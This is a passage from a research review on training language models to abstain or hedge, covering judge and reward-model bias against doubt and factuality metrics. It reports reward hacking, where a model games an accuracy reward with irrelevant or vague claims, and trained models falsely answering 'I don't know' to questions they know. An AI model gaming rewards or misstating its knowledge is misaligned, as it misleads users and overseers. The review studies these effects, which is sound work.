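|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.7 | 18.7 | 41.7 | 12.6 |
| Judge's rating of quality | 55.0 | 18.0 | 42.3 | 11.5 |
| 1 only if no contradiction | 53.9 | 17.9 | 43.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of supported claims | 42.2 | 14.9 | 38.4 | 11.7 |

The model trained on a judge's rating is a rough control because it also had further reinforcement learning, but without a reward for accuracy. On AlpacaEval, one of the two models trained to avoid contradictions scores 1.1 points lower than this control and the other scores 0.7 points higher. On Arena-Hard, one scores 0.1 points lower and the other 1.0 points higher. AlpacaEval has 805 requests, so chance can easily shift a win rate by three points. These results agree with those of Yang and colleagues.

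The AlpacaEval figures in the table are corrected for length, but the larger model's win rate also stayed level without that correction, at 59.4% before training and 59.3% after, even though its answers became shorter.

Coding scores also stayed about the same or improved. On two sets of programming problems, the larger model's scores went from 83.5% to 86.1% and from 67.4% to 67.6%, while the smaller model lost less than a point on each. This shows that a model can learn to abstain on factual questions without losing its ability to program. GPT-4 may still have been right about the LLaMA 2 model's code, because the models and training methods differ.

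The reward for supported claims did much more harm, lowering the larger model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Chen and colleagues found that a model can earn this reward by adding true but irrelevant facts, or by replacing useful details with vague statements that are hard to get wrong. The same model's mathematics and code scores barely changed, so testing only those subjects would not have shown the decline.

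Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever a version of the model fell by more than 10% on any test of general ability. This is sensible for building a product, but it limits how large a loss the experiment can show. A developer who kept training might see a larger one. The rule evidently didn't prevent a larger drop in the model rewarded for supported claims, whose AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so the comparison between the two accuracy rewards may not be entirely fair.

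### A stricter reward halves the win rate for creative writing

Wang, Yang and colleagues reported a conflicting result in *From Refuse to Richness* (August 2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 4,000 requests. Half the requests came with documents to draw on, and the rest were a general sample of real chatbot conversations. The strictest reward was 1 if every factual sentence was supported by the document or by reliable general knowledge, and 0 otherwise.

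The researchers then tested the models on creative-writing requests from Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 comparing each story or other piece with one from a fixed baseline model:

| Reward used in training | Win rate, Qwen3 4B | Win rate, DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.8% | 4.6% |
| Full support only | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Full support, coverage and preference | 29.2% | 5.8% |
| Coverage only | 37.6% | 5.6% |

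Coverage is the share of checklist points that an answer includes. Other language models write the checklist for each request in advance. Preference is a small bonus an answer gets if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer.

The reward for full support nearly halved Qwen's win rate and cut DeepSeek's by about two-thirds. DeepSeek's win rate was so low to begin with that its figures can't show much about differences between good stories.

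The reason is probably that the reward penalises unsupported sentences but not missing ones, so the safest policy is to write less. On factual tests, the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen and from 19.4 to 8.6 for DeepSeek. A model trained this way may also put less detail into stories, which depend on invention.

It is puzzling that Wang and colleagues found such a large loss when Chen and colleagues, who also used an all-or-nothing reward, found almost none. The two studies' checks may treat invented details differently, because such details usually contradict no web page but may well lack support. If a user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper called Maren, the name passes the check Chen and colleagues used, but could fail the one Wang and colleagues used if it is read strictly. Chen and colleagues also trained only on requests that called for checkable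 facts, and stopped early if a general ability declined.

The focus on contradictions can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, and the AlpacaEval score fell because the model gave less relevant answers. The tests also differ, since AlpacaEval averages scores across many kinds of request, and a fall confined to creative writing could largely disappear in that average.

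### Training for accuracy without abstention

Other studies train models to make fewer false claims without specifically teaching them to admit doubt. They are weaker evidence about honesty training, but they show that judged helpfulness can fall as accuracy rises. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested them on six sets of requests for factual information. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the original model's, so a 50% win rate means no change.

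Fine-tuning and training on pairs of more and less accurate answers raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 68%, but the win rate was only 37.8%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy alone gave a win rate of 43.5%. Adding a bonus for answers that beat the original model's raised it to 54.4%, with almost the same accuracy. The bonus is similar to the final test because both use a language model to judge which answer is better, though the judge during training was a smaller Llama model.

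An example from early in that project shows what the judge was reacting to. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then gave a long list of facts about immigration law. Nearly all the claims in the reply were true, but few of them answered the question.

Claims that such training doesn't make models less helpful also need independent checks. The 2024 paper on the FLAME training method reported that the method made a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model more accurate, and that the model still won 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons against a version with ordinary training. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both models in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They also found a gain in accuracy, but their FLAME model won only 37.7% of comparisons, or 38.6% after correcting for length.

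The choice of requests can't explain a gap of more than 13 points, but changes in the set-up might. FLAME's developers never released their reward models, so Amatya and colleagues substituted others. They also used a newer judge and trained each model only once. They caution that they can't isolate the cause, but the loss appears at two stages of their rebuilt training. After fine-tuning alone, the accuracy-focused model scored 19.3% against the same ordinary model, compared with 26.1% for a conventionally fine-tuned one.

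The most extreme change in Amatya and colleagues' experiments was in response length, which can be measured without a judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with FAITH, a 2026 method that estimates whether the model knows an answer and rewards it for refusing when it doesn't. The average length of its short biographies fell from 274 words to 3.

FAITH fine-tunes the model on reference answers from trivia datasets, such as a name or a date, before reinforcement learning begins. The model didn't refuse to write the biographies, but they had already shrunk to three words by the end of this fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also trained on trivia, but for known questions they used the model's own replies, which are usually longer than the reference answers. Teaching a model honesty could therefore ruin its emails, even if the damage came from the length of the training examples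 rather than from learning to admit ignorance.

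## Do judges mark an answer down for admitting doubt?

Honesty training may lower a model's helpfulness score partly because the judge penalises phrases such as "I'm not sure". Researchers can measure this penalty by adding such phrases to a finished answer and having the judge score it again.

### The same answer with doubt added

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tests this with a benchmark called EMBER. Its question-answering part uses 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote the answers, and people had already marked them right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a strengthener such as "I am confident" and once with a weakener such as "I'm not sure". These phrases came from a list of the ones language models use most, in *Relying on the Unreliable* by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024). EMBER uses the top twenty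 of each kind, in proportion to their frequency. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand and edited about 2% of them.

The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the model's answer, and replied "yes" or "no" to whether the answer was correct. It didn't need to know the subject, because it only had to compare the answer with the reference. These are the results for GPT-4's answers, 844 of them right and 156 wrong:

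| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Right: strengthener | Right: weakener | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong: weakener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

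Every judge accepted fewer right answers when they contained a weakener. In the paper's description, GPT-4 Turbo is an exception that favours such answers, but the main results appear to have that judge's figures for right and wrong answers swapped. The figures above are based on the paper's breakdown by question set, where GPT-4 Turbo shows the same pattern as the other judges.

The judges also rejected more wrong answers when these contained a weakener, but only because they rejected more of all answers that expressed doubt, not because they were better at spotting errors. GPT-4's true accuracy is 84% whether it answers plainly or hedges every answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, its measured accuracy is 81% when it answers plainly and 64% when it hedges. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the measured accuracy falls from 88% to 42%.

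Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because a judge could read about a quarter of the weakeners on the list as abstaining or as denying the answer. These are "I don't know", "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "not be entirely accurate". GPT-4o changed its verdict from correct to incorrect on 19% of the right answers, so it might have objected mainly to these phrases. Llama-3-8B did so on 47%, so it must have rejected many ordinary hedges too.

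The size of the penalty also depends on which system wrote the answer. Weakeners lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 19 points on GPT-4's right answers, but by only 6.6 points on the Bing chatbot's.

### A hedged answer against a plain one

The second part of EMBER has 823 instructions, such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds, each with one right and one wrong response. The judge picks the right one, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often it succeeded:

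| Judge | Both plain | Only the right one hedged | Only the wrong one hedged | Both hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 93.1% |

When both responses hedge, judges' accuracy hardly changes, even though many individual verdicts do. EMBER therefore also reports a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that change from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. For Llama-3-8B, hedging both responses changed 10.1% of verdicts from correct to incorrect and 12.0% from incorrect to correct, so accuracy rose by only 1.9 points while the switch rate was 22.1%.

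Comparing one model before and after honesty training is most like the columns where only one response hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* found a large effect when neither response was deliberately wrong. Llama-3-70B, acting as the judge, chose GPT-4o's answers over those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. That fell to 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers.

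Few models hedge every answer. If a share $s$ of the answers contains a weakener and the average effect per hedged answer stays the same, the win rate falls by about $35.8 \times s$ points. With one answer in ten hedged, the win rate under a judge like this one would fall by about 3.6 points even if the content were unchanged. That is more than any AlpacaEval loss Chen and colleagues recorded for their all-or-nothing accuracy reward.

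The same bias can't have lowered helpfulness scores much in Yang and colleagues' test of everyday tasks, because the scores barely fell. Either CONFIDENCE-VERB rarely used its phrases of doubt and certainty in emails and summaries, or the judges didn't mind them. Counting the phrases would show which explanation is right.

Changing the judge's instructions doesn't reliably help. When Llama-3-70B judged GPT-4's right answers, expressions of doubt lowered the judge's accuracy by 3.0 points with the ordinary prompt, 4.3 points with a warning that such phrases may be deceptive, and 13.6 points when it had to reason before deciding. But in the pairwise test, reasoning first reduced the drop from 16.5 points to 7.7.

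### Tests of newer judges

EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier. *Style over Substance* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on a harder task, reviewing scientific papers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, without changing the findings. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 1.5 in the originals. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed one version at a time and scored it from 1 to 10.

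The confident versions got better reviews consistently across the judges. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the judges reward confident rhetoric regardless of the science. However, some of the cautious versions' lower marks may be fair, because the rewriting may have altered some claims. In one example, a method that works "while preserving" a paper's content becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it, which is a weaker claim. On an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals, the cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. The cautious score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the hedges and strengtheners.

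The judging procedure also affects how much judges favour assertive answers. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured how far the judges' choices shifted towards it. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary procedure, at most 2 points with the best alternative and 8 to 14 with the worst.

Newer judges have improved in some other ways. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that LLM judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever change their verdict when two answers swap places. The paper tested the effect of emotional tone, but not of doubt, and found a serious weakness in typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from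 99% to 42%. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as LLM judges, so researchers may well use them to score helpfulness, but should first test how hedging affects their verdicts.

### Reward models penalise doubt more directly

RLHF relies on a reward model trained on people's preferences. If it scores doubt too low, training will discourage the model from expressing it.

Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model from OpenAssistant questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?", each followed only by the opening words of a reply. Plain openings got an average reward of 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86. Researchers commonly convert a gap of $d$ between two rewards into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$ that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings therefore gives a predicted 99.7%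 chance that people will prefer the plain one. But the replies stopped before giving an answer, so the scores measure only the effect of the opening phrase.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used complete answers. They took right and wrong answers from four sets of questions, including school mathematics and MMLU, and checked how often each of five reward models scored the right answer higher. They then put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer and left the wrong one plain. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average:

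| Reward model | Loss when the right answer hedges | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 |

A negative loss means that hedging the right answer raised accuracy. The OpenAssistant model, the one Zhou and colleagues tested, has the smallest loss here, partly because it's poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Skywork-Llama-8B, which topped a leading ranking of reward models at the time of the study, scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time on the mathematics questions.

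### Removing one direction

The last column comes from a correction that doesn't retrain the reward model. Before producing a score, the model represents the whole answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues collected these lists for plain and hedged versions of the same answers, averaged each group and subtracted the plain average from the hedged one. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction $p$ that roughly represents hedging. They then removed the part of each new list that lies along this direction:

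$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For example, if the list has only two numbers and $p$ is (0.6, 0.8), a plain answer might give (2, 1). Hedging moves it three units along $p$, to (3.8, 3.4). The plain answer then lies two units along $p$ and the hedged one five. Subtracting the part along $p$ from each leaves (0.8, −0.6), so both versions get the same score.

Real representations don't line up so neatly, and the corrected models still distinguish hedged answers from plain ones. On average, though, they no longer score a right answer lower for being hedged. Their average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones, was 70.1% both before and after the correction. This suggests the penalty for hedging contributed little to their ability to judge quality.

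### Do people penalise doubt too?

Judges that mark down hedged answers are measuring human preferences correctly if people dislike those answers as much as the judges do. The evidence on whether people do seems to conflict.

EMBER had nine people judge whether 100 answers matched the reference, with three people judging each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% both on plain answers and on those with strengtheners, and 87.0% on those with weakeners. If we treat the 300 judgements of each version as independent, the margin of error for the difference is about five points. A small human bias is therefore possible, but one as large as GPT-4o's, whose accuracy fell by about ten points on a similar mix of answers, is unlikely.

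Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets used to train reward models, in which raters had chosen between pairs of texts. Phrases expressing uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When a text with such a phrase was paired with a plain one, raters chose the uncertain text 9% less often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that human annotators are biased against uncertainty.

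This difference may reflect errors in the hedged texts rather than a dislike of doubt itself, since models tend to hedge when they are wrong. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. A rater who noticed errors and ignored the phrasing would therefore still reject hedged texts more often. EMBER avoids this problem by keeping the content the same.

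The two groups also had different tasks. EMBER's participants only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer. Preference raters usually have no reference and choose the text they like better, so they may use confidence as a clue to quality. People can therefore be fair when checking facts and still prefer a confident answer when they can't check. In any case, the tendency in the preference data is slight compared with the reward model's near-certain preference for plain openings.

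### What users do with a hedge

Judges' preferences don't show whether hedging helps the user. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it does with a game in which an AI agent answers questions about obscure capital cities. Players can rely on the agent's answer, which earns a point if it's right and loses one if it's wrong, or look the answer up later for no points. Half of the agent's answers are wrong.

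In a first experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of each reply. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when those words expressed certainty and about 10% when they expressed doubt. They also relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, so people take the absence of doubt as a sign of confidence.

Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well:

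| Marvin's behaviour | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident about five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Doubtful about five right answers | 66% | 98% |

In the first two groups, Marvin used misleading phrases only in the first 20 rounds. In the third group, Marvin expressed confidence only when right and doubt only when wrong, and players made good decisions 97% of the time over the whole game. So hedges helped people who knew nothing about the subject, as long as the hedges were accurate.

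Needless doubt did more immediate damage than false confidence, because players looked up answers that Marvin already had right. But those players recovered fully once Marvin's phrasing became accurate, while players who had seen confident errors did not. The latter group also began relying on some answers that Marvin had expressed doubt about, all of which were wrong. A judge scoring one reply at a time can account for the annoyance of a needless hedge but not for this longer-term loss of trust.

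### When is it fair to mark doubt down?

A hedge on an easy answer, such as the MD5 hash of "hello", deserves a lower helpfulness score because it makes the user check the answer needlessly.

We can work out when a hedge is worth its cost by extending the break-even calculation. Suppose doubt makes the user check, checking costs $k$ and it always turns up the right answer. A hedged answer is then worth $1-k$. A plain answer with a probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - c(1-p)$, where $c$ is again the harm from an error. The hedge is better when

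$$p < 1 - \frac{k}{1+c}$$

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and having to check does a fifth as much harm, expressing doubt is useful whenever the answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. When checking takes almost no effort, expressing doubt is useful for almost any answer.

A fair penalty for hedging should therefore depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong. Fein and colleagues propose an ideal order that reflects this and matches OpenAI's ranking of outcomes if abstention is left out. Under this order, a judge may deduct points for hedging a right answer but shouldn't rank that answer below a confident error, and it should give some credit for hedging a wrong answer.

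The uncorrected reward models fail this test. On MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B could already pick the right answer, it scored the plain version of that answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time. On questions where it couldn't, and hedging therefore made more sense, it still did so 98.6% of the time. After the correction, the figures fell to 65% and 34%. The corrected model still favours plain answers, but mainly on questions where it can pick the right one.

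EMBER's question-answering results show a different kind of failure. The judges had to decide whether an answer was correct, so even a needless hedge should not have affected their verdicts. These results don't show how many points the same judges would deduct when scoring helpfulness, where style legitimately counts. Researchers could measure that by having a judge score the helpfulness of plain and hedged versions of both reliable and unreliable answers, then checking whether the deduction shrinks or reverses for the unreliable ones.

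### When the judge supplies the training reward

A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts are used as the training reward, because they change the model's behaviour as well as its score. Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 families before and after RLHF. The earlier versions used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF versions used more expressions of certainty.

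Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what happens when a judge's reward is meant to teach abstention. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions in 814 runs. The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

The effect depends on how strict the judge is. Suppose it accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong answers with probability $f$. A model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer when

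$$pt + (1-p)f > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the judge is so lenient that $f$ exceeds one half, even an answer that is certainly wrong earns more on average than "I don't know", so the model has no reason to abstain. If the judge is so strict that $t$ is below one half, the model should abstain even on questions it always gets right.

Yue and Vance found that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge, at its normal setting, accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Models trained on its rewards learned to answer everything. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when trained with the judge, compared with 11 when an answer key supplied the reward.

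The researchers then made the judges stricter, until each accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The four judges now accepted 13% to 45% of the right answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Because this was below one half, abstaining earned more reward than answering. They accepted 54% to 92% of the right answers about present-day states, so answering earned more there. After training, Llama refused to name 89% to 98% of the former states' capitals it had known, but only 1% to 6% of the present-day states' capitals it had known.

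Very few examples caused this. Llama correctly answered only twelve questions about former capitals among the 750 training questions, and the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it knew, none of which had been in its training questions. It had named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 attempts before training, but afterwards it said "I don't know". When Yue and Vance blocked those words, the Llama models trained with the four strict judges gave the right capital in 95% of the cases they had refused, so they had not forgotten the answers.

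To confirm the cause, they copied the verdicts of a less strict Qwen judge, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Even in the second case, it abstained on only 6% to 8% of questions overall, so its overall abstention rate would not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

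A developer can also make a judge stricter by accident. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026), a longer prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors from 1 to 44 and cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3%, mostly because the model changed "true" verdicts to "false". The same change raised GPT-5.5's errors from 0 to 5 and lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 13 to 5.

Training can use the model's own consistency instead of a judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 answers agreed, Yue and Vance treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the answer key. They refused only about one in ten of the questions about former capitals whose answers they had known. The method did worse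 for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Raising the cutoff from 20 to 27 fixed this, but finding the right cutoff requires a sample of questions with known answers.

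## What happens to long factual answers?

A biography or an explanation contains dozens of statements, some true and some false. A model can therefore become more truthful just by leaving out the statements it is least sure of. The reader gets fewer errors but also less information, so a fair assessment has to measure both.

### Scoring by atomic claims

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes." The place and the year are right, but she won two prizes. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed splitting such text into atomic claims and checking each one against a source such as Wikipedia. In the ChatGPT biographies they studied, 40% of sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't. An answer's score is its precision:

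$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims and $S$ is the number that the source supports. The sentence about Curie scores 67% because the source supports two of its three claims. Human checkers gave ChatGPT an average of 58%, but its score fell from about 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure.

Min and colleagues warn that precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Their average also excludes answers where the model abstains, which ChatGPT did for 14% of the people it was asked about.

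Precision can be misleading. The FAITH model that Amatya and colleagues trained wrote extremely short biographies, with an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. Yet it had the highest precision on biographies of the six models they compared, at 37.4%, against 35.1% for the untrained model.

A common remedy is to combine precision with a measure of detail called recall. The researcher picks a number $K$ of correct claims that a good answer should contain, and the two measures become one score, F1@K:

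$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad \text{F1@}K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The choice of $K$ can decide which answer wins. Compare a long answer in which 18 of 30 claims are right with a short one in which all 8 are right:

| $K$ | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 57% |
| 10 | 75% | 89% |

Researchers often set $K$ to the median number of claims in a pool of models' answers. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool could move the score of identical answers by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

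Automatic checkers also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting true claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had checked. Where the two agreed, 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted were true, but so were 35% of those it had rejected. Its web search had found no support for those true claims.

### Why longer answers are less accurate

Min and colleagues noticed that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500.

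Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's biographies become less accurate as they go on because the model states its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. When they put a false detail in the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue, the rest was just as accurate as before, which suggests that early mistakes don't cause the later ones.

The decline is gradual, though. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words must be right. Cutting the biography from 500 words to 100 would then lose about 8.5 correct claims for each error avoided, compared with about 9.5 if sentences were deleted at random. For a model that already knows its subject, shortening an answer is a poor way to remove errors, and honesty training has to lose fewer correct claims for each error it removes.

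### Removing doubtful claims or listing them

Wu and colleagues tried to teach models which claims to leave out. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long answers written by people. These answers contain details the model never learned well, and imitating them may teach it to supply such details whether or not it knows them.

To find those details, Wu and colleagues split each training answer into claims and measured the model's uncertainty about each one. This measure is high when the model assigns high probability to other words that would contradict the claim. For example, if an answer gives the year 1932 but the model assigns nearly as much probability to 1934, the claim scores high. They labelled the highest-scoring quarter of all claims "uncertain".

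In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the training answers without the uncertain claims. Models trained on the rewritten answers became more truthful, but an LLM judge rated them less helpful. Both p-values were about 0.000015, so all sixteen pairs of results must have moved in the same direction on each measure. The judge was told to ignore correctness, so it gave no credit for removing false claims, and its ratings overstate the loss in helpfulness.

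Wu and colleagues then tried a method called UNIT, which keeps every training answer intact and adds a list of its uncertain claims at the end. They found no significant loss of truthfulness or helpfulness compared with ordinary fine-tuning. UNIT's helpfulness score averaged 0.2 percentage points lower across the eighteen comparisons they report. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the margin of error is about 1.8 points, so any general loss was probably small.

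However, the researchers removed the list before the judge saw the answer. The result therefore shows that learning to write the list didn't make the text above it worse, but not whether people would find an answer with such a list more or less helpful.

The usefulness of UNIT's lists of possible errors would depend on how well they picked out false claims, and they did this poorly. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model listed and the share of true claims that it left off. Random lists would score 50%, and UNIT's scored between 50.5% and 54.7%. A model would score 54% if, for example, it listed 29% of its false claims and 21% of its true ones. In a biography with ten of each, it would list about three false claims and two true ones, and the reader would get no warning about the other seven errors.

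Better training could improve the lists only slightly, because even the best cutoff on the underlying uncertainty measure scored about 62%. When a training answer had more than ten uncertain claims, UNIT replaced the list with a general statement that most of the information might be wrong, which a reader can't use to decide what to check.

### A reward for answers without errors

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues let the model learn what to omit. An LLM judge split each long answer into claims and checked them against reference documents. The answer scored 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for lacking detail and up to 0.2 for faulty formatting.

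The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after this training, in the version where the reward covered only the model's final answer, not its reasoning. In LongFact, the model writes detailed explanations on many subjects. In the document test, it answers questions about a long text that the user supplies. The last column is calculated from the claim counts and accuracies.

| Test | Claims per answer | Claims that were right | Answers with no wrong claim | Correct claims lost per error avoided |
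|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9% → 96.2% | 38.0% → 74.7% | 5.1 |
| Supplied document | 8.5 → 4.5 | 83.6% → 92.6% | 47.1% → 82.4% | 2.8 |
| Biographies | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% | 5.0% → 44.0% | 0.22 |

Accuracy rose on all three tests, but the loss of correct claims varied widely. On LongFact, the trained model left out 9.5 correct claims and 1.9 wrong ones per answer. On biographies, it left out 2 correct claims and more than 9 wrong ones. The untrained model got most of its biographical claims wrong, so leaving them out removed little correct information.

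The figures for answers with no wrong claims make the trained model look better than it is, because an answer with no claims counts as correct. Wang and colleagues found that their trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography requests, which would mean that only about 14 of the 44 error-free answers per hundred requests were biographies. Excluding refusals, the biographies contained about 7.4 claims each, still less than half as many as before.

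The loss of detail depends on the training set-up. In another version of the training, the model also wrote a summary of its reasoning, and the reward covered that summary. Qwen then made 14.7 claims per LongFact answer, and 97.3% were right, so it kept more detail without losing accuracy. The other model in the study, MiMo-7B, made 15.9 claims per answer in both versions, down from 23.3. Each of these tests used only about 100 requests, so part of the difference for Qwen could be due to chance.

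Wang and colleagues also tested the models on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Qwen's score fell from 62.5% to 55.0% on the 2024 problems and from 50.0% to 43.3% on the 2025 ones, a drop of about two of the 30 problems each year. MiMo's score rose from 49.2% to 66.6% and from 39.2% to 49.2%. The researchers suspect that Qwen lost some of its skill because their training data was worse than the data its developers had used. The training also included mathematics problems, a quarter of them unanswerable by design, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reward for long answers.

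### Why this reward favours brevity

An all-or-nothing reward gets harder to earn with every claim. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all 20 claims in an answer will be right with probability

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The chance of earning the reward is 59% with five claims and 100% with none. Adding a claim can never raise that chance, however useful the claim is.

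The deduction of up to 0.2 for thin answers was supposed to counteract this. Suppose the judge deducts 0.2 from a bare answer with five claims, 0.1 from one with ten and nothing from one with twenty. The average rewards would be:

| Claims in the answer | Each claim 90% likely to be right | Each claim 99% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

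The deduction therefore makes adding detail worthwhile only for a model that is almost never wrong. At 90% accuracy per claim, the answer without the added detail scores three times as high as the full answer.

Errors cluster in some answers, which weakens the effect. Qwen's original LongFact answers averaged 22.6 claims at 89.9% accuracy. If errors were independent, only 9% of those answers would be free of mistakes, but 38% were. Zhao and colleagues found that errors within one biography are only weakly related, so the clustering probably comes from differences between subjects. A model may get everything right about a famous river and a lot wrong about an obscure treaty, so even under this reward it can give details about the river with little risk.

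The checking rules add to the pressure. The judge is told to treat a claim as unsupported unless a passage clearly backs it up, and not to use its own knowledge. For questions without a supplied document, the model couldn't see the reference texts, so it could lose the whole reward for stating a true fact that was missing from them.

Wang and colleagues tried two more ways to restore detail. One added a reward when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's answer to the same question, but the number of claims hardly rose. They suspect that the judge kept preferring the new, shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors, even though it was told to ignore accuracy. The other made the reward rise with the number of claims, up to the number in the original answer. The answers became longer, but accuracy on all three tests was the lowest of any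 version.

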